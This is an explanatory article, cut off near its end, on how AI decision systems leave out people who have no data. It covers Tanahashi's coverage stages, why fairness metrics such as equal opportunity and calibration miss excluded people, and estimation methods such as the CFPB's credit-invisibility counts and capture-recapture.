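# Finding harms to people who never appear in an AI system's outputs

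## What does it mean for an AI system to leave people out?

Banks, employers, hospitals and governments use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or a benefit. Such a system can harm people by judging them wrongly or by never considering them. The MIT economist Catherine Tucker (2025) gives a hypothetical example in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*. An auditor checks whether an AI system that screens loan applications approves people of different races or genders at different rates. The rates may be equal, but people with no credit history, no formal employment record and no stable address may never reach the stage where the system decides. The audit misses them because it only compares approvals among people who got a decision.

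An AI system excludes a person when it ought to serve them but gives them no result. Exclusion differs from mistreatment, in which the person gets a bad result, such as a wrong score, or a refusal that a similar applicant from another group would not have received. Burnham points out in *How algorithmic data deserts exclude consumers* that someone can audit and challenge a biased model's result, while an excluded person may never receive a score at all.

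Exclusion can be hard to distinguish from mistreatment. If a lender automatically refuses everyone without a credit score, an excluded person gets a refusal letter even though nobody has assessed them. If the system instead fills the gap in their file with a guess, they get a score, but probably a less accurate one, so fixing the exclusion can lead to mistreatment.

The target population is everyone the system should serve or whose life its decisions affect, whether or not it holds data on them. For the lender, that means every adult in its market who might want to borrow, not only those who apply. Coverage is the share of that population, or of one group in it, that the system or its data includes. If 10,000 adults in a town might want a loan and the system can score 8,000 of them, coverage is 80%. If it can score 90% of the homeowners and 65% of the renters, the coverage gap is 25 percentage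 points. Selection is any process that determines who enters the data, from owning a phone to having had an earlier loan. An external benchmark is a source independent of the system, such as a census or a household survey, that shows who should be included. The figure of 10,000 has to come from such a source because it can't be worked out from the lender's own files.

### Where people drop out

People can fall away at many points between the target population and the final logged outcome. In rough order:

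1. They are absent from the training data. Voice-recognition software struggles with women and non-white speakers, as Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic exclusion*, notes, because developers trained it on too narrow a range of voices.
2. They have no phone, account or record. Boston's Street Bump app detected potholes through drivers' smartphones, so poorer neighborhoods, with fewer smartphones, sent in less data.
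3. They never see the offer. Advertising algorithms are less likely to show women content about careers in science and engineering.
4. They don't apply, or they give up. A teenage boy with a drug problem doesn't seek treatment because he doesn't know that his local clinic offers it free, to take an example from the World Health Organization's (WHO's) *Handbook for conducting an adolescent health services barriers assessment (AHSBA)* (2019).
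5. Nobody can match their records. A misspelled name on a loan file stops an analyst from joining it to the same borrower's other files.
6. The system returns no score. A company that sells consumer profiles looks a person up and sends back nothing.
7. The system rejects them, so nobody learns the true outcome. A bank that turns an applicant down never finds out whether she would have repaid.

Two of these are not strictly exclusion. People absent from the training data usually still get a result, though often a poor one, and the rejected applicant also got a result. They belong on the list because the data that would reveal the harm to them do not exist either. The rejected applicant's missing outcome also affects the bank's next model, which the bank will train on the people it approved.

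Failed matches and missing scores are common. To combine records about one person, an analyst needs a key, an identifier that stays the same across all of them. Names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses all serve as keys, and all of them work worse for poorer people. Tucker cites research on how often the poorest American households move, frequently into shelters or short-term housing with no lasting address. Phone companies reassign almost 35 million US numbers a year. The evidence on misspelled names is thinner. Researchers merging loan data for another purpose mentioned at conferences that Black borrowers' records had more errors and were harder to join.

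There are firmer numbers on missing scores. Tucker, Nico Neumann and a third colleague recruited 35,000 panelists and asked fourteen data brokers (firms that compile and sell consumer profiles) to predict the age and gender of the person behind each panelist's browser cookie. The most productive broker made 14,342 predictions, and seven made fewer than 550. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) later examined who gets a profile. Sapiezynski (2024), a member of that team, reports that in five field tests with fifteen brokers, better-off consumers were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be accurate. So exclusion and mistreatment tend to fall on the same people, and an auditor who checks only the accuracy of existing profiles will find only part of the damage.

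### Tanahashi's model of coverage

Counting people stage by stage comes from public health. In a 1978 paper, T. Tanahashi of WHO objected that the coverage of a health service was usually measured by little more than whether people had a service within reach. *Effective Coverage in Health Systems*, a history of the idea, reports that researchers rarely cited Tanahashi's paper for about thirty years, then cited it heavily from 2012.

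Tanahashi divided coverage into five stages. *Unmet needs for hypertension diagnosis among older adults in Myanmar* describes them as the people for whom the service is available (availability coverage), those who can use it (accessibility coverage), those who are willing to use it (acceptability coverage), those who do use it (contact coverage), and those who receive effective care (effectiveness coverage).

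The arithmetic is easy. *Identifying implementation bottlenecks for maternal and newborn health interventions in rural districts*, a study from Tanzania that adapts the model, divides the number of people who meet a stage's condition by the whole target population:

coverage at stage *k* = *N*ₖ / *N*

Here *N* is the target population and *N*ₖ is the number of people who have met the conditions of every stage up to *k*. Since *N* is fixed, coverage cannot rise from one stage to the next, and the largest fall shows where the service loses the most people.

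Figures for antenatal care in remote parts of Bangladesh show why the fixed denominator matters. *Bottleneck analysis of maternal and newborn health services in hard-to-reach areas* uses slightly different stages from Tanahashi's. Availability was 75%. Of women who had recently given birth, 50.3% lived within an hour's travel of a local health center, 33.5% used the care, and 13.6% had adequate care. Effective coverage was zero. An auditor who had only the health centers' registers would start from the 33.5% who came, divide 13.6 by 33.5, and report that about 41% of patients received adequate care. The figure for the whole target population is 13.6%, and the registers have no record of the two thirds of women who never came.

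Acceptability is the stage that people who evaluate software are most likely to forget, I suspect because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

Some people stay away from a service they could use. WHO gives the example of girls who don't ask for a service because they fear that the provider will scold them or break confidentiality. Similarly, a person who expects a lender's software to refuse them may not apply. Only someone who talks to people outside the clinic will learn of such cases, which is why WHO's *Handbook for conducting assessments of barriers to effective coverage with health services*, a later and more general guide on the same model, covers non-users as well as users.

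Tanahashi's model carries over to AI systems fairly well. Its contact stage is roughly when an application arrives and the system's logs begin. After that, an AI system can lose people in ways the model's five stages don't distinguish, such as through a failed match or a missing score.

### Tucker's "algorithmic exclusion"

Those later losses are Tucker's subject. In 2023 Tucker defined algorithmic exclusion as outcomes in which an algorithm cannot make a prediction about people, because the conditions behind social inequality also leave their data poor or missing. She explains the idea with a standard equation:

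*Y* = *Xβ* + *ε*

*Y* is the outcome to predict, such as the chance that a person repays a loan. *X* is the data about that person, *β* is the weights the system has learned from other people's data, and *ε* is the error. Most work on algorithmic bias concerns *β*, since training data from an unequal society can produce skewed weights. Tucker is concerned with gaps in *X*, where the weights may be good but the system has no data about the person to multiply them by.

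Tucker's December 2025 restatement defines the term as "failure or harm arising from insufficient input data", and applies it to when a trained system tries to make a prediction about a particular person. She compares it to a car's GPS in a tunnel. The map is still accurate and the software still works, but without the car's position the system can't show the driver which lane to take. She wants lawmakers to name this harm alongside bias.

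The definition fits people with no record, people whose records don't match and people for whom no score comes back. It does not fit the woman who never saw the job advertisement or the boy who never went to the clinic, because no system lacked data it needed to make a prediction about them. Exclusion is therefore broader than algorithmic exclusion in Tucker's sense. Her own examples sometimes go beyond her definition. She includes inaccurate predictions from patchy data, which are mistreatment rather than exclusion. She also includes Tiberius, the system that allocated COVID-19 vaccines in the United States using survey data from 2018. It needed no real-time data on any individual, and the harm she has in mind comes from surveys that undercount some groups.

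Others wrote about the problem before Tucker. Lerman (2013), in *Big Data and Its Exclusions*, warned that governments and companies would ignore the needs of billions of people who rarely do the things that big data captures. Albert and Delano (2022), in *Algorithmic Exclusion*, used Tucker's phrase before she did, to describe designers leaving a group out of an algorithm's development. They also argue that the goal should not be to include everyone, and Tucker partly agrees. Her 2023 paper mentions the Romani and Sinti people whose unusual naming practices and frequent moves helped them escape Nazi persecution. A person may be much better off if a policing or deportation system cannot find them. An evaluator can try to measure low coverage, but whether it is a harm depends on what the system does to the people it includes.

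### Two senses of "missing data"

Statisticians have a large literature on missing data, and it deals with some of this problem. The textbook chapter *Missing Data Concepts and Motivating Examples* follows Little and colleagues (2012) in defining missing data as values that are not available but would be meaningful for the analysis if observed. The typical case is a table with one row per person and some empty cells, perhaps because a patient skipped a question or a laboratory forgot to take a blood sample. The analyst can count the empty cells, see whose they are, and estimate their contents from the rest of the row.

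The artist Mimi Ọnụọha uses the word "missing" differently, to mean that something does not exist but should. Her installation *The Library of Missing Datasets* (2016) is a physical repository of things that a data-rich society has left out of its records. In *Missing Data*, Jungs de Almeida, Klein and D'Ignazio build on this meaning. They apply the term to information that goes unrecorded despite demands to collect it and make it available, and also to data that are sparse, neglected or deliberately removed.

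Their main example is Argentina under military rule, where the government arrested people who then disappeared. In 1980, families and human rights groups petitioned the government to publish a list of the people it had taken. Statisticians had no public table with gaps they could fill. CLAMOR, an organization based in Brazil, collected about 7,000 names. After the dictatorship ended, the state ran its own search, starting from CLAMOR's names, and counted 8,961 people. Organizations of the victims' mothers and grandmothers put the true number at 30,000.

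A loan applicant whose income field is blank is missing in the statistician's sense, while an adult with no file anywhere is missing in Ọnụọha's sense. To call that adult missing, someone first has to argue that they should have been in the data. Choosing a target population requires the same kind of judgment. If a lender defined its target population as "people who submitted a complete application", its coverage would be close to 100% however many people it had failed to reach.

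### What the logs contain

An evaluator who starts with the system's own logs will find much more about some of these people than others. A rejected applicant has a full entry, apart from the outcome. A request that came back without a score may have left an error code, if the engineers chose to keep it. A failed match is harder to spot, because one person with two unjoined records can look like two people with little data each. A half-finished application may still be stored on a server. A person who had no phone, never saw the offer or decided not to apply has left no record, and may not know that there is anything to complain about.

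Tucker is more optimistic in one passage, where she argues that missing data are by nature observable because software can flag a required input that is absent when the system makes its prediction. This works for the applicant with the blank income field. But software cannot flag an empty cell in a row that does not exist, and Tucker explains elsewhere in the paper that for many excluded people there is "no row in the dataset".

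Boston had a version of this problem with its pothole app. Smooth streets produced few reports of bumps, but so did rough streets where few drivers had smartphones, and nobody could tell them apart from the reports alone. The city ran a competition for better algorithms to analyze the data, which attracted 700 solvers and 19 submissions, but no algorithm could recover bumps that no phone had registered. Tucker reports that Boston eventually let only city staff collect data with the app. Staff can drive down every street because the city has a map of them, but an evaluator looking for missing borrowers or patients seldom has a complete list of people to work from.

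## Why can a system pass a fairness test while excluding people?

The usual tests of whether an AI system treats groups fairly, called outcome-based fairness metrics, compare how often each group gets a good decision or how often the system gets each group wrong. They include only people the system has processed, so the evaluator doesn't need a list of everyone the system should serve. A system can therefore get a perfect score even if it lost a third of one group before making its first decision.

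### Four common metrics

For a system that decides who gets a benefit, *Y* = 1 means that a person is truly eligible (for a loan, that they would repay it), *Ŷ* = 1 means that the system approves them, and *G* is their group. If the system also gives a score, *R* is that score, read as the chance that the person is eligible. *P*(A | B) is the share of people with B who also have A.

Demographic parity holds when the system approves the same share of each group, eligible or not:

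*P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = A) = *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a lender could meet this condition by picking good borrowers from one group and bad borrowers from the other, so long as the percentages matched. They proposed two conditions that take eligibility into account. Equal opportunity holds when eligible people in each group have the same chance of approval:

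*P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = A) = *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B)

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who are not eligible, so the system must also wrongly approve them equally often in each group:

*P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

Calibration is about the score. Of the people in a group who score 70%, 70% should turn out to be eligible, and likewise for every other score *r* and every group *g*:

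*P*(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *G* = *g*) = *r*

Hardt and colleagues call criteria like theirs "oblivious" because they depend only on how decisions, groups and outcomes occur together. With two groups, an auditor sorts people into eight categories by whether they were eligible, whether they were approved, and whether they belong to group A or group B. The counts in those categories are enough to compute the first three metrics, but they leave out anyone who never got a decision.

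For the purpose of defining fairness, Hardt and colleagues could assume that they knew the true distribution. An auditor has to estimate it from records. If *S* = 1 marks a person who is in the data, an auditor who tests for equal opportunity is really comparing

*P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = A, *S* = 1) with *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B, *S* = 1)

The other metrics pick up the same extra condition, although published audits rarely write it down.

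### How 80% becomes 48%

For example, two groups might each have 1,000 eligible people. The data include 950 of the eligible people from group A and 600 from group B, and the system approves 80% of those included from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Eligible people in the data | 950 | 600 |
| Eligible people approved | 760 | 480 |
| Approval rate among eligible people in the data | 80% | 80% |
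| Approval rate among all eligible people | 76% | 48% |

Equal opportunity holds exactly, yet 76% of eligible people in group A get the benefit and only 48% in group B. When excluded people get nothing, the true rate is coverage among the eligible times the measured rate:

*P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *g*) = *P*(*S* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *g*) × *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *g*, *S* = 1)

The product is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 for group A and 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 for group B. The fairness test compares only the last factor, which is 0.80 for both groups.

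If excluded people have another way to get the benefit, the identity needs another term. Suppose a caseworker approves 30% of the 400 eligible people in group B whom the system never sees. Those 120 approvals raise the true rate from 48% to 60%. An evaluator therefore has to find out what happens to people outside the system instead of assuming they get nothing.

Retuning the model to approve more people in group B cannot close the gap. Even if the system approved every eligible person from group B in its data, it would reach only 60% of the group's eligible people, compared with 76% in group A. Equalizing the true rates without finding the missing 400 would require approving fewer people in group A.

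The coverage figure in the identity is also harder to get than it looks, because it measures coverage among eligible people, while a census would give coverage among everybody. The two can differ a lot, for example if the renters a lender cannot score are more or less likely to repay than those it can.

Calibration also misses excluded people, because it checks only whether scores are right for the people who have them. A lender that scored just ten people in group B, all correctly, would pass.

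In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) treat the choice of population as one of the decisions people make before applying any fairness formula. A bail model assesses people the police have arrested, and a lending model assesses people who applied, perhaps because a lender sent them an offer. If police target minorities, or a lender discourages some people from applying, a model may meet every fairness criterion for the people it assesses and still be part of an unfair process.

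Staff at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, search a commercial platform for suitable candidates and send shortlists to employers. In an audit titled *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from 2017 to 2022. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance. Hiring rates were also similar across age groups. But the records contained almost nobody aged 55 or over, though this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labor force. The audit had no hiring rate to compare for them, and the gap appeared only when the auditor compared the agency's records with Spain's labor force survey.

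The agency may not have failed these older people. They may never have registered, searches and employers' requirements may have screened them out, or somebody may have cut the dataset off at a certain age while preparing it. Galdón-Clavell leaves all three explanations open. A count of practically zero in half a million entries looks more like a cut-off than like older people's reluctance to sign up. Whatever the cause, anyone using these records to test for age discrimination would have had no evidence about the group most likely to suffer from it.

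### Selection also distorts the measured rates

So far the 80% has been correct for the people in the data, and the problem came from multiplying it by different coverage rates. But it may be wrong for people outside the data. This matters when an organization trains and tests a model on only some people and then applies it to everyone, as lenders do when they train a model on past borrowers and use it to judge all applicants.

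Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* that in such a setting, the error rates an auditor measures for each group generally don't approach the true rates, however many records the auditor collects. The measured rate equals the true rate if, among people in the same group with the same outcome, the model's decision is unrelated to whether a person appears in the data. That is unlikely in lending, because the old and new decisions rely on many of the same facts, such as income.

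They also tried existing fairness algorithms on training data with gaps. One of their datasets came from COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. An algorithm meant to give two groups equal rates of favorable predictions left a difference of about 2 percentage points in the training data. The difference was about 27 points in the test data, in the opposite direction.

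Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, give the most detailed explanation of why the error would fall on one group in particular. They distinguish the people in the training data (*S* = 1 in the notation here) from the target population, to whom the model will apply. A developer chooses a score threshold for each group so that equal opportunity holds in the training data, and Kallus and Zhou examine what happens to it in the target population.

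Their measure, the inequity of opportunity, is the approval rate among eligible people in group A minus the rate among eligible people in group B. Zero means equal opportunity, and a positive number means group B is worse off. The adjustment makes this difference zero in the training data. They call any inequity that remains in the target population "residual unfairness".

To calculate it, let *F*(*θ*) be the share of a group's eligible people who score at or below the threshold *θ*, and whom the model therefore wrongly refuses. This share may differ between the data and the target population, so define the difference for each group:

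Δ(*θ*) = *F*(*θ*) in the data − *F*(*θ*) in the target population

Kallus and Zhou's Proposition 1 states that, for a model adjusted in this way,

inequity of opportunity in the target population = Δ_A(*θ*_A) − Δ_B(*θ*_B)

Suppose the developer has set the thresholds so that the model wrongly refuses 20% of eligible people in both groups' records, but in the target population it refuses 25% in group A and 40% in group B. Then Δ is −5 points for A and −20 points for B, and the inequity is the difference, 15 points. The approval rates for eligible people, 75% in group A and 60% in group B, also differ by 15 points. The 20% cancels in the subtraction, so the inequity depends on whether the records misrepresent one group more than the other, not on how accurate the model looked in testing.

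Kallus and Zhou call the usual cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". Suppose a loan officer approved group A applicants with good or middling credit but approved group B applicants only if their credit was excellent. The creditworthy people from group B in the bank's files would then all have high scores, so a developer who wants to approve 80% of them could set a high threshold and meet that target in the bank's data. When the bank opens the model to all applicants, the threshold rejects creditworthy members of group B with middling scores, so a model that passed the fairness test repeats the loan officer's harsh treatment of that group.

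A sensible lender would favor high scorers in both groups, so the records probably overrepresent high scorers in both. Kallus and Zhou show that group B still loses if its high scorers are more overrepresented than the other group's across the range of thresholds that the developer might use. They simulated 100,000 loan applicants in two groups, one of which had fewer bank accounts and more missed payments on average. Any model that approved the same share of creditworthy people in each group's records put the poorer group at a disadvantage among all applicants, for shares between 58% and 95%.

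If a person's chance of entering the data depends only on their group, the adjusted model stays fair in the target population. In the earlier example, this would mean that the 600 people from group B are a random draw from the 1,000. The measured 80% approval rate would then be correct, and a model that later served everyone would approve 80% of everyone eligible. But if the other 400 remain outside the system, still only 48% of the 1,000 get the benefit.

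### New York's stop-and-frisk records

Kallus and Zhou tested the theory on police data from New York City. Under the city's stop, question and frisk policy, officers could stop and question people in public on reasonable suspicion, and sometimes search them. They stopped around 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of those stops led to no evidence of a crime. The records cover only people whom officers stopped.

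Kallus and Zhou trained a model on these records to estimate whether a person suspected of illegally carrying a weapon was innocent. They imagined that the police would use it to choose whom to stop. The favorable decision here is to leave a person alone, so wrongly targeting an innocent person corresponds to wrongly refusing an eligible borrower. They adjusted one version of the model to satisfy equal opportunity and another to satisfy equalized odds, then estimated how each would treat the whole city's population.

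| | Equal opportunity: innocent people targeted | Equalized odds: innocent people targeted | Equalized odds: weapon carriers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group, in the stop records | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| White, in the city | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| Black, in the city | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| Black Hispanic, in the city | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| Other, in the city | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| White Hispanic, in the city | 20% | 22% | 12% |

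In the stop records, the first version targets 11% of innocent people in every group. In the city, it still targets 11% of innocent white people, but 14–15% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people. The version with equalized odds narrows these gaps but doesn't remove them, and it misses white people who carry weapons more often than it misses armed people in other groups.

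The city figures are estimates, since nobody has searched a random sample of New Yorkers. Kallus and Zhou got them by reweighting the records. If Black residents of one precinct accounted for 2% of stops but 1% of the city's population, each of their records would get a weight of 0.5. Kallus and Zhou took the population figures from the 2010 American Community Survey and capped the weights at 10.

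This works only under some strong assumptions. One is that the data are missing at random, meaning that among people alike in race, precinct and everything else on the officer's form, whether the police stopped them is unrelated to whether they carried a weapon. Kallus and Zhou defend this assumption by arguing that officers cannot know before a search what it will find. But an officer may notice something the form doesn't record, and then the assumption fails. Kallus and Zhou concede that it can also fail in lending, where applicants may go to another lender for reasons related to their creditworthiness.

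They also assume that race and precinct account for all the remaining difference between the people stopped and the city's residents. Within one race and one precinct, residents whom the police never stopped must resemble those they did stop in sex, in the location of the stop and in 30 recorded reasons for suspicion. That is hard to believe, because one of the reasons is "furtive movement", and most people walking to work would not give an officer any reason to write it down. The ordering of the groups fits the theory, but I would not rely on the exact percentages.

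Here the groups that are harmed are over-represented in the data, because the police stopped them disproportionately. An evaluator who looked only for groups with low coverage would have missed them. According to the theory, when officers stop people from one group on flimsy grounds, the records fill with innocent members of that group who look obviously innocent to the model. A threshold fitted to those people is too strict for the rest of the group.

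The direction of the error can even reverse within a single dataset, depending on who is missing. Kallus and Zhou removed the lowest-income tenth of cardholders from a set of credit card records, and a wide range of models that they adjusted on the remaining records put younger people at a disadvantage. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the models put older people at a disadvantage. An evaluator who knows only that poor people are missing therefore can't tell which group the fairness test will put at a disadvantage.

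### What carries over to the full population

Selection affects some fairness properties more than others. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) work out which in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. A disaggregated evaluation reports a model's performance separately for each group. To isolate the effect of selection, the researchers consider an ideal model that has learned the true chance of the outcome for every kind of person in the selected data. They then ask which fairness properties it would have in the full population.

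Besides calibration they examine a weaker property called sufficiency, under which a given score means the same thing in every group, even if it is wrong:

*P*(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *G* = A) = *P*(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *G* = B)

For an ideal model that uses both a person's recorded features and their group, the answer depends on what determines who enters the data:

| Entry to the data depends on | Calibration carries over | Sufficiency carries over |
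|---|---|---|
| Recorded features, group, or both | Yes | Yes |
| The outcome alone | No | Yes |
| The outcome together with features or group | No | No |

A "no" means that accurate prediction in the selected data doesn't guarantee the property, though it might hold by luck.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people with the same recorded features, and 200 people in each group are ill. A clinic's records include 80% of the ill people and 40% of the healthy people in both groups, which is 160 ill and 320 healthy people from each. A model trained on these records will estimate everyone's risk at 33%. The true rate is 20%, so the model is miscalibrated for the full population, but by the same amount for both groups. Now suppose ill people in group B find it harder to get to the clinic, and the records include only 40% of them. The model will then estimate the risk at 33% for group A and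 20% for group B. Both estimates match the illness rates in the clinic's records, so the model looks calibrated for each group when tested on those records. But if a hospital gives extra care to people with higher scores, group B will get less of it, even though the two groups are equally ill.

Equalized odds fails more easily. The most accurate model usually violates it even in complete data, because the outcome is more common in some groups than in others. Pfohl and colleagues find that accurate prediction guarantees equalized odds in the full population only when people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features in every group, the model does not use group membership, and selection does not depend on group.

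Calibration often holds for people outside the data even when error rates don't. A calibrated score describes people with particular features, so if those features alone determined who got into the data, the score remains accurate for similar people who were left out. An error rate is an average over a whole group, so it changes when the mix of people in the group changes. Goel and colleagues reach a compatible result for lending. If software made past lending decisions from recorded features alone, a developer can use the approved loans to learn how likely a given kind of applicant is to repay. If human officers made those decisions using unrecorded impressions, the developer may not be able to learn even that.

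An auditor cannot tell from the selected data which row of the table applies. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that a disaggregated evaluation of such data may be invalid unless the evaluator states what drove selection. Evaluators often know only part of what drove it. For such cases, *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) estimates how badly a model might perform in a target population nobody has fully observed. The method needs summary statistics for that population and full records of at least some of the variables that caused the selection. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a disparity measured among accepted people does not account for the disparity among people the decision-maker rejected.

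### Groups that researchers leave out

Fairness researchers also remove people from their own data. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) reviewed 142 publications that used 36 datasets. None recorded religion. Three datasets recorded disability or a health condition, but no experiment used that information to define the groups it compared.

They looked most closely at the COMPAS data, which cover defendants in Broward County, Florida, in six racial categories. Sixty-nine publications used these data, and 59 of them gave enough detail to show how the researchers handled race. In 38, the researchers deleted some racial groups, and in another 20 they merged groups, for instance into "African-American" and "Other". Only the remaining publication, which left the data unchanged, kept Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups. These defendants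 had been through the courts and had risk scores on file, so they had not been left out of the data for lack of a phone or credit record, or because of a misspelled name.

Simson and colleagues suspect the reason is convenience. Using two groups simplifies many fairness methods and makes benchmarks easier to compare. Rates based on a handful of people are also statistically unstable. They recommend reporting results for small groups along with the uncertainty. The Barcelona audit did roughly this for its 285 entries from non-binary candidates. It found that non-binary candidates reached the shortlist less than a third as often as men, and called the finding indicative because the sample was so small.

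The way researchers prepare the data can also decide which model looks fairest. Nine publications used the records of a Portuguese bank's telemarketing calls, and between them they prepared the data in seven ways. They differed in the version of the dataset, whether they compared people by age, job or marital status, and the age at which they divided young from old. Simson and colleagues trained the same 13 models under each of the seven preparations and ranked them. The rankings by predictive performance were similar, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the rankings by equalized odds had an average correlation of 0.04. A model among the fairest under one preparation could therefore be among the least fair under another.

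Software sometimes removes people without anyone deciding to. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Missing Values*, found that two of the four fairness toolkits they examined deleted every row with a blank cell. A third deleted whole columns, and users of the fourth had to deal with the blanks beforehand. In a dataset of US adults that researchers often use to predict income, 7.4% of rows had a blank, mostly under occupation or type of employer. Men were more likely than women to earn over $50,000, by 19.5 percentage points among all rows but only 11.2 points among the rows with blanks. Deleting those rows raised the measured gap to 19.9 points. In data on the passengers of the *Titanic*, deletion lowered the gap in survival between first class and the other classes. The researchers could measure these small changes because the incomplete rows were still in the file.

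## How can evaluators count people who have no record?

Evaluators can't look up people who have no record, but they can sometimes estimate how many there are. They can subtract the number of people on record from the size of the population, or compare two incomplete lists and use the overlap to estimate how many people both lists miss. Both methods give only a count, so someone still has to go out and find a sample of these people to learn who they are or what happened to them.

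### Subtracting records from the population

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) uses subtraction to estimate how many adults have no credit record. Three nationwide agencies keep these records of people's loans and payments, which lenders' scoring models rely on. The CFPB calls adults without a record "credit invisible". Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara (2015) made the first estimate, for December 2010, in *Data Point*.

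The 2010 census counted 235 million adults. To estimate the number of credit files, the CFPB used a sample of one in every 48 files from one of the agencies, with names and addresses removed. The sample held 4.91 million files, so the total was about 236 million. At face value, there were more credit files than adults, and no adult lacked one.

The total was too high because many people have more than one file. When a lender reports a new account, the agency tries to match it to an existing file. If it can't find a unique match, it starts a separate file, known as a fragment. Each fragment makes the subtraction miss one adult who has no file, because the borrower's extra file is counted as if it belonged to that adult.

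Brevoort and colleagues therefore removed the files of people who had died or lived outside the fifty states. To remove fragments, they dropped any 2010 file that had disappeared by December 2014, often because the agency had merged it into another, and any file with no year of birth in either 2010 or 2014, since agencies depend on birth dates for matching. That left 25.9 million adults, or 11.0%, without a file. Without the two rules for fragments, the estimate would have been about 7 million.

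In June 2025 the CFPB cut the 2010 estimate almost in half. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB’s credit invisibles estimate*, explain that the old sample lacked files containing only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the subtraction counted people with such files as having none. The 2015 report also made a smaller mistake in the other direction by accepting files that showed only lenders' inquiries and no use of credit. Correcting only this mistake would have raised the estimate from 11.0% to 12.0%. With a new 2% sample that includes the missing kinds of file, the estimate is 13.5 million adults (5.8%) for 2010 and 7.0 million (2.7%) for 2020.

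| Share of US adults | 2010, first published | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File with a score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| File without a score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| No file | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

The original count of people with files was about 12 million too low. That error was less than 6% of the corrected count, but it nearly doubled the estimate of people without files, because that estimate is a small difference between two much larger numbers. The problem gets worse as coverage improves. About 251 million adults had a file in 2020, so a 1% error in that count would change the estimate of 7.0 million adults without files by 2.5 million, or more than a third.

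Brevoort and colleagues did not foresee the direction of the error either. They thought their estimate was probably a little low, because they had kept files that held only a debt in collection and suspected that some were fragments. The method is also slow. The CFPB could not identify the fragments among the 2020 files until December 2024, when it could see which files had disappeared.

The correction mostly moved people from "no file" to "file without a score". The share of adults without a score, for either reason, fell only from about 19% to about 18%. A lender that requires a score would turn both groups away. But only people with an unscored file appear in the agency's data, so an evaluator can count them directly, without subtracting anything. In 2020 they made up 9.8% of adults. A little over half of them had files with no recent activity, and the rest had too few accounts with enough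 payment history.

The size of each group affects what people think should be done. In American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was*, Jennifer Tescher, founder of the Financial Health Network, argues that people with a credit file but no score now deserve more attention. Kelvin Chen of the Consumer Bankers Association suggests that having no file may now be rare enough to handle case by case.

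### Estimating from the overlap of two lists

Capture–recapture, which epidemiologists borrowed from ecology, works without the trustworthy population total that subtraction needs. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back, and later counts how many fish in a second catch have marks. For people, two lists replace the two catches.

Suppose a clinic's register has 600 of a town's adults, a food bank's list has 500, and 300 people are on both. The register then includes 60% of the food bank's clients. If those clients are as likely to be on the register as other adults in town, the register's 600 people are 60% of all the town's adults, so the town has 1,000 adults.

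In general, if the lists have *n*₁ and *n*₂ people and share *m*, the share of the second list that is also on the first should equal the first list's share of the whole population *N*:

*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*, so *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, which here gives 600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000 people. The two lists together name 800 different people, because 600 + 500 counts the shared 300 twice. So an estimated 200 people are on neither list.

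| | On the food bank's list | Not on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the clinic's register | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Not on it | 200 | 200 (estimated) | 400 (estimated) |
| Total | 500 | 500 (estimated) | 1,000 (estimated) |

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* (Vuillermoz, Aouba and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to homeless people, whom official records rarely identify. One list came from a charity that hears of homeless people's deaths from associations, relatives and the press. The other consisted of the 241 death certificates on which a doctor had mentioned homelessness. The researchers traced 754 of the charity's 1,145 cases in the national database of deaths, and 27 of those were also among the 241. The estimate is 754 × 241 / 27, or 6,730 deaths, so the certificates covered about 4% of the total and the charity's full list about 17%.

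With so few shared cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4,381 to 9,079. One more match would have lowered the estimate by about 240. Matching was also difficult because the medical data had no names, so the researchers had to compare age, sex, place and date of death.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation depends on four assumptions. The lists must be independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Everyone must have the same chance of getting onto a given list. The evaluator must match records correctly. And the population must be closed, so that nobody enters or leaves between the two lists.

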